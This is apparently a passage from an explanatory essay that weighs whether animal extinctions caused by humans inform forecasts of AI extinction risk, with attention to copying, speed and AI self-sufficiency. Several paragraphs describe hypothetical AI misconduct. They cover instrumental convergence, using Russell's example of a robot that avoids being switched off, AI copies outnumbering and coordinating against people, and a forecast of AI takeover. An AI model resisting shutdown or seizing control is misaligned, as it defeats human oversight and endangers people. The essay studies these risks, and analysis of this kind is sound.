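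| AI might not need the living world | Raises it once AI is self-sufficient | Moderate | AI might also have less reason to stay on Earth |

The ability to design AI is probably the most important reason to lower the prior. People can test an AI, change its training or decide not to build it, whereas moa could not influence what kind of people reached New Zealand or warn each other about them. But people can recognize a danger and still fail to stop it. No single community in New Zealand could have saved the moa alone, and companies and countries competing to build AI face a similar problem.

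Training on human writing gives AI far more knowledge of what people value than hunters had of what mammoths needed. It is unclear whether this training also makes AI care about what people value. People know a great deal about gorillas, and this knowledge has helped conservationists protect them, but it has not stopped other people from clearing the forests where gorillas live.

Copying gives AI an advantage that no animal has had. A human population that grows by 1% a year takes about 70 years to double, but the number of copies of an AI can double as soon as enough chips are available. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that even AIs with roughly human abilities could outnumber people, and would have the advantage if they worked together. Copying also helps safety testing, because testers can put identical copies through thousands of different situations, but any fault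 they miss may be present in every copy.

Speed matters because the animals that did best against people may have had the longest time to adapt. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Africa, where large animals evolved alongside humans and mostly survived, as a reason for hope that people could similarly adapt as AI develops. But African animals had hundreds of thousands of years or more, while Hendrycks imagines many generations of AI passing within minutes. People can learn and change their laws without waiting for evolution, so they should adapt much faster than moa could, but they may still be too slow.

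Human newcomers also needed a living environment. If they had destroyed all the plants and animals on an island, they would have starved. That limit existed in every past case, but it would not apply to a self-sufficient AI, which would need energy, minerals and a way to cool its machines. Such an AI could do far more damage without harming itself. It would also compete with people less directly than *Homo sapiens* did with Neanderthals, because it would not need the same food.

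These differences overlap, so a forecaster should not adjust the prior separately for each one. Fast copying, for example, is part of why AI may improve faster than people can adapt. The adjustments also change over time. AI needs people today, which is a strong reason to put the risk of extinction well below what the animal record suggests. That reason would not apply to a self-sufficient AI that people could not reliably control, and the factors that raise the prior would then matter much more.

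### Arguments that do not need the animals

Some of the main arguments about AI risk do not depend on extinctions. One is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to protect itself and gain resources. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then fetch the coffee. Boudry and Friederich set this argument aside, so their reply to Hendrycks does not refute it. Boudry objects to it separately in Quillette, arguing that it relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

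Rodriguez summarises an interview whose guest expects enormous pressure to build a robot economy run by superintelligent AI, because whoever does so first will gain huge economic and military advantages. The guest expects AI takeover and human extinction by default, because AI could pursue its goals better without people. Whether this forecast is plausible depends on what goals AI is likely to have and whether governments could slow the race, and the fate of the mammoths has almost no bearing on either question.
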